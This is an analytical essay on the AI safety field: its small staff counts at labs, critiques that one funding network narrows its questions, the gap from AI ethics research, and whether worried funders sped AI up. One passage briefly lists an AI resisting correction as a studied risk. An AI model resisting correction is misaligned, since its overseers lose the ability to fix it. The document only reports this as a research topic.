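In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Olson (2026) complained that AI companies' spending on safety staff seems negligible compared with their spending on more powerful systems. *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, Mint's reprint of the column, cites a count by Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm that searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. Glass.ai found 373 people working full-time on safety at four AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, or about 3 per cent of their more than 11,000 employees.

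Glass.ai counted 119 people working on safety at Anthropic, while the 2025 estimate has 40. Its broad count included temporary fellows and people who keep chatbots from harming users' mental health. Anthropic still called 119 too low, because staff throughout the company work on safety, but it gave no alternative figure. The size of the field therefore depends heavily on what counts as safety work, and only the companies could say how many people do each kind.

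The growth rate may matter more than the total. The number of technical safety researchers has grown by about 21 per cent a year since 2010. One reader of the estimate thought that research on making AI more capable was growing by 30–40 per cent a year. If that research grows by 35 per cent a year and safety research by 21, safety research will shrink by about two-fifths relative to it in five years.

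### Shared money and shared ideas

A larger field could still ask the same few questions, a criticism Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp made in their 2021 paper "Democratising Risk". They examined the field's founding texts, rather than surveying anyone, and identified three assumptions behind the techno-utopian approach: a future with the most advanced technology could contain enormous value, failing to reach it would be an existential catastrophe, and people today must make sure it comes about, by exceptional measures if necessary.

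Someone who accepts all three may see a world that deliberately gives up some technologies as a disaster in itself. Cremer and Kemp argued that a small, unrepresentative group shouldn't decide for everyone else what counts as a disaster, especially if it goes on to advise governments.

Cremer later wrote that when she and her co-author showed drafts of their paper to colleagues, some urged them not to publish it and others worried that they and their institutes would lose funding if it came out. Outsiders can't check these conversations, but they show how one dominant funder could narrow a field without rejecting any applicants, because researchers might avoid a subject if they guess that the funder would disapprove.

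In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues examined four parts of the AI safety community: online forums and career advice, forecasting, research, and prize competitions. They concluded that recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other. For example, a student might get career advice, research questions and prize money from people who already share one view of the danger. The study describes this culture well, but it has no comparison group, so it can't show whether the culture is unusual. Newcomers to economics or particle physics also learn from senior researchers which questions are interesting.

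*Understanding AI Alignment Research* (2022), by Jan Kirchner and four colleagues, used software to sort articles and forum posts by their wording. It found several subfields growing side by side, each with its own leading figures and ways of communicating. That is more variety than the critics suggest. But the study only analysed what people in the field had written, so it couldn't detect questions that nobody there was asking.

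The best answer to Cremer and Kemp is that people can reject all three assumptions and still worry about AI. Parents who have never thought about colonising space still don't want their children to die. Yoshua Bengio and other senior scientists came to the subject without a background in transhumanism. FHI and CSER employed the two critics while they wrote. Belfield argues that AI researchers have won arguments with governments and employers partly because they share a coherent culture. A group that spends its time disputing first principles may get very little done.

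Funders could test the charge fairly cheaply by preparing two versions of real proposals, one justified by the value of the far future and one by the safety of people alive today, and assigning them to evaluators at random. If the first version did much better, the critics would have a strong case. Funders could also publish the topics of the applications they reject, which would show whether proposals on unusual questions are rejected or never submitted.

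### The divide from AI ethics

Critics often cite AI ethics as an example of what the network leaves out. Researchers in that field study harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions about loans or policing, and ask who should be held responsible. Some of them argue that talk of extinction takes money and attention away from people AI is hurting now. Some safety researchers reply that calls for justice are too vague to build into a system.

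Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, tried to measure how far apart AI safety and AI ethics research are. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025. They filtered these with a list of keywords and then a language model, which left 6,442 papers on safety or ethics, by 20,690 authors. They called a paper pure safety if it matched only safety keywords and pure ethics if it matched only ethics keywords. Each group made up about 45 per cent of the papers, and fewer than a tenth were mixed.

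The main measure is the share of collaborations that stay within one field. Among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, this share was 83.1 per cent. If two groups of similar size chose their co-authors at random, it would be about 50 per cent, so the separation looks large.

Part of this result comes from the definitions, though. Roytburg and Miller used the same papers to classify people and to identify who had collaborated with whom. A pure safety author therefore can't have a pure ethics co-author, because their joint paper would make at least one of them mixed. Any collaboration across the divide has to involve someone with a mixed record, and such authors made up 51 per cent of the network. The published percentages fit together only if everybody belongs to one field or the other, so the study seems to have assigned each mixed author to a field. Classifying each author only by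 papers written without the other co-author would avoid the problem.

A few busy people connect almost everyone in most research networks, and the study also gives little evidence that safety and ethics are different. The best-connected 5 per cent of authors lay on 88.1 per cent of the shortest routes between the two fields, and Roytburg and Miller treat this as a sign that a few people hold the fields together. (Their abstract says 5 per cent of papers, but the results are for authors.) However, the figure was still 86.4 per cent when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random. There is better evidence that the fields are separated. Only 16.9 per cent of pairs with one author from each field could reach each other in five steps, compared with 21.5 per cent under random labels, which is a real but modest gap.

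The study covers only conference papers. It leaves out journals, preprints and company reports, and co-authorship can't show whether people read each other's work.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh question the border between existential-risk research and other work on AI safety. In November 2023 they searched two large databases for research on making AI safe, robust or aligned, and added papers by following references from eleven influential ones. They found 2,783 papers and kept 383 after reading them. They sorted the dangers these papers address into eight kinds. The most common was noise and outliers, meaning errors and odd cases in a system's data. The least common was undesirable behaviour, which includes a machine resisting correction and is much closer to what worries MIRI. They see most of this research as a continuation of the safety engineering used in aviation, and they warn that presenting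 AI safety as a matter of extinction puts off people who would otherwise help.

A search for words like "robust" will find plenty of ordinary engineering. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that the review also leaves out LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where the network does much of its arguing. The review therefore shows that a great deal of safety research exists outside the network, but gives little evidence of how broad the network is. This partly helps the network's defenders, because if hundreds of other researchers are working on faulty data and biased decisions, a few charities can reasonably specialise in extinction risk.

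Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi directly tested the claim that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. In three experiments published in 2025, they showed news headlines about AI to 10,800 people. Headlines about catastrophe made readers more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about bias and other immediate harms, which concerned them more anyway. This is good evidence about the public, but it doesn't cover funders or ministers, who have to divide fixed budgets. To test the claim for funders, someone would have to check whether grants for AI ethics fell, or grew more slowly, at the foundations that took up existential risk.

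### Did the network speed AI up?

The most serious charge is that people who feared advanced AI helped to build it. In February 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that Eliezer Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate its development. DeepMind's founders met Peter Thiel, an early investor, through the Singularity Institute's annual summit, and Tallinn also invested. Worries about existing companies' AI also helped lead people to start new ones. According to Mint, Altman and Elon Musk started OpenAI partly in response to Google's purchase of DeepMind, promising to build AI for humanity's benefit, and Amodei later left OpenAI to start a company more focused on safety.

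The network also supplied AI companies with money and staff. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI a grant of $10 million a year, roughly a third of OpenAI's spending in 2017. Tallinn, Dustin Moskovitz and FTX invested in Anthropic, and the careers charity 80,000 Hours advertises jobs at AI companies.

Much of this would have happened anyway. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, over 30 times the size of Open Philanthropy's grant. By then Google's researchers had invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, without needing encouragement from people worried about extinction. The network probably mattered most around 2010, when hardly any investors would fund research on human-level AI. Old correspondence could show whether DeepMind had other offers of funding. If DeepMind had none, the network may have brought the race forward by years.

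Defenders also argue that if someone is going to build dangerous AI, it should be someone who takes the danger seriously. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the project behind Arab48's report that some leaders of AI companies think stopping alone could make things worse if their rivals carried on. Geoffrey Irving, who worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before Resolution, counters that companies can decide to reduce risks without waiting for everyone to coordinate. Rosie Campbell, who worked on policy at OpenAI until 2024, recalled that the company had split into more separate groups, which made it harder to influence the technology's direction.

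Recent events support both sides. In September 2026 Amodei called for slower development so that safety measures could keep up, Altman endorsed the idea, and OpenAI postponed a more powerful model. Company leaders who had never heard of the argument might have done none of this. But OpenAI and Anthropic kept releasing new models that month as they competed for customers.

As a made-up example of the dispute, suppose each extra year of preparation would lower the chance of catastrophe by half a percentage point, and the network made dangerous AI arrive two years earlier. The network would then have added one percentage point of risk, and its people inside the companies would have to remove more than that for it to have reduced risk overall. Companies could supply some of the missing evidence by publishing how often their safety staff asked to delay or change a model, and how often those requests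 were granted.
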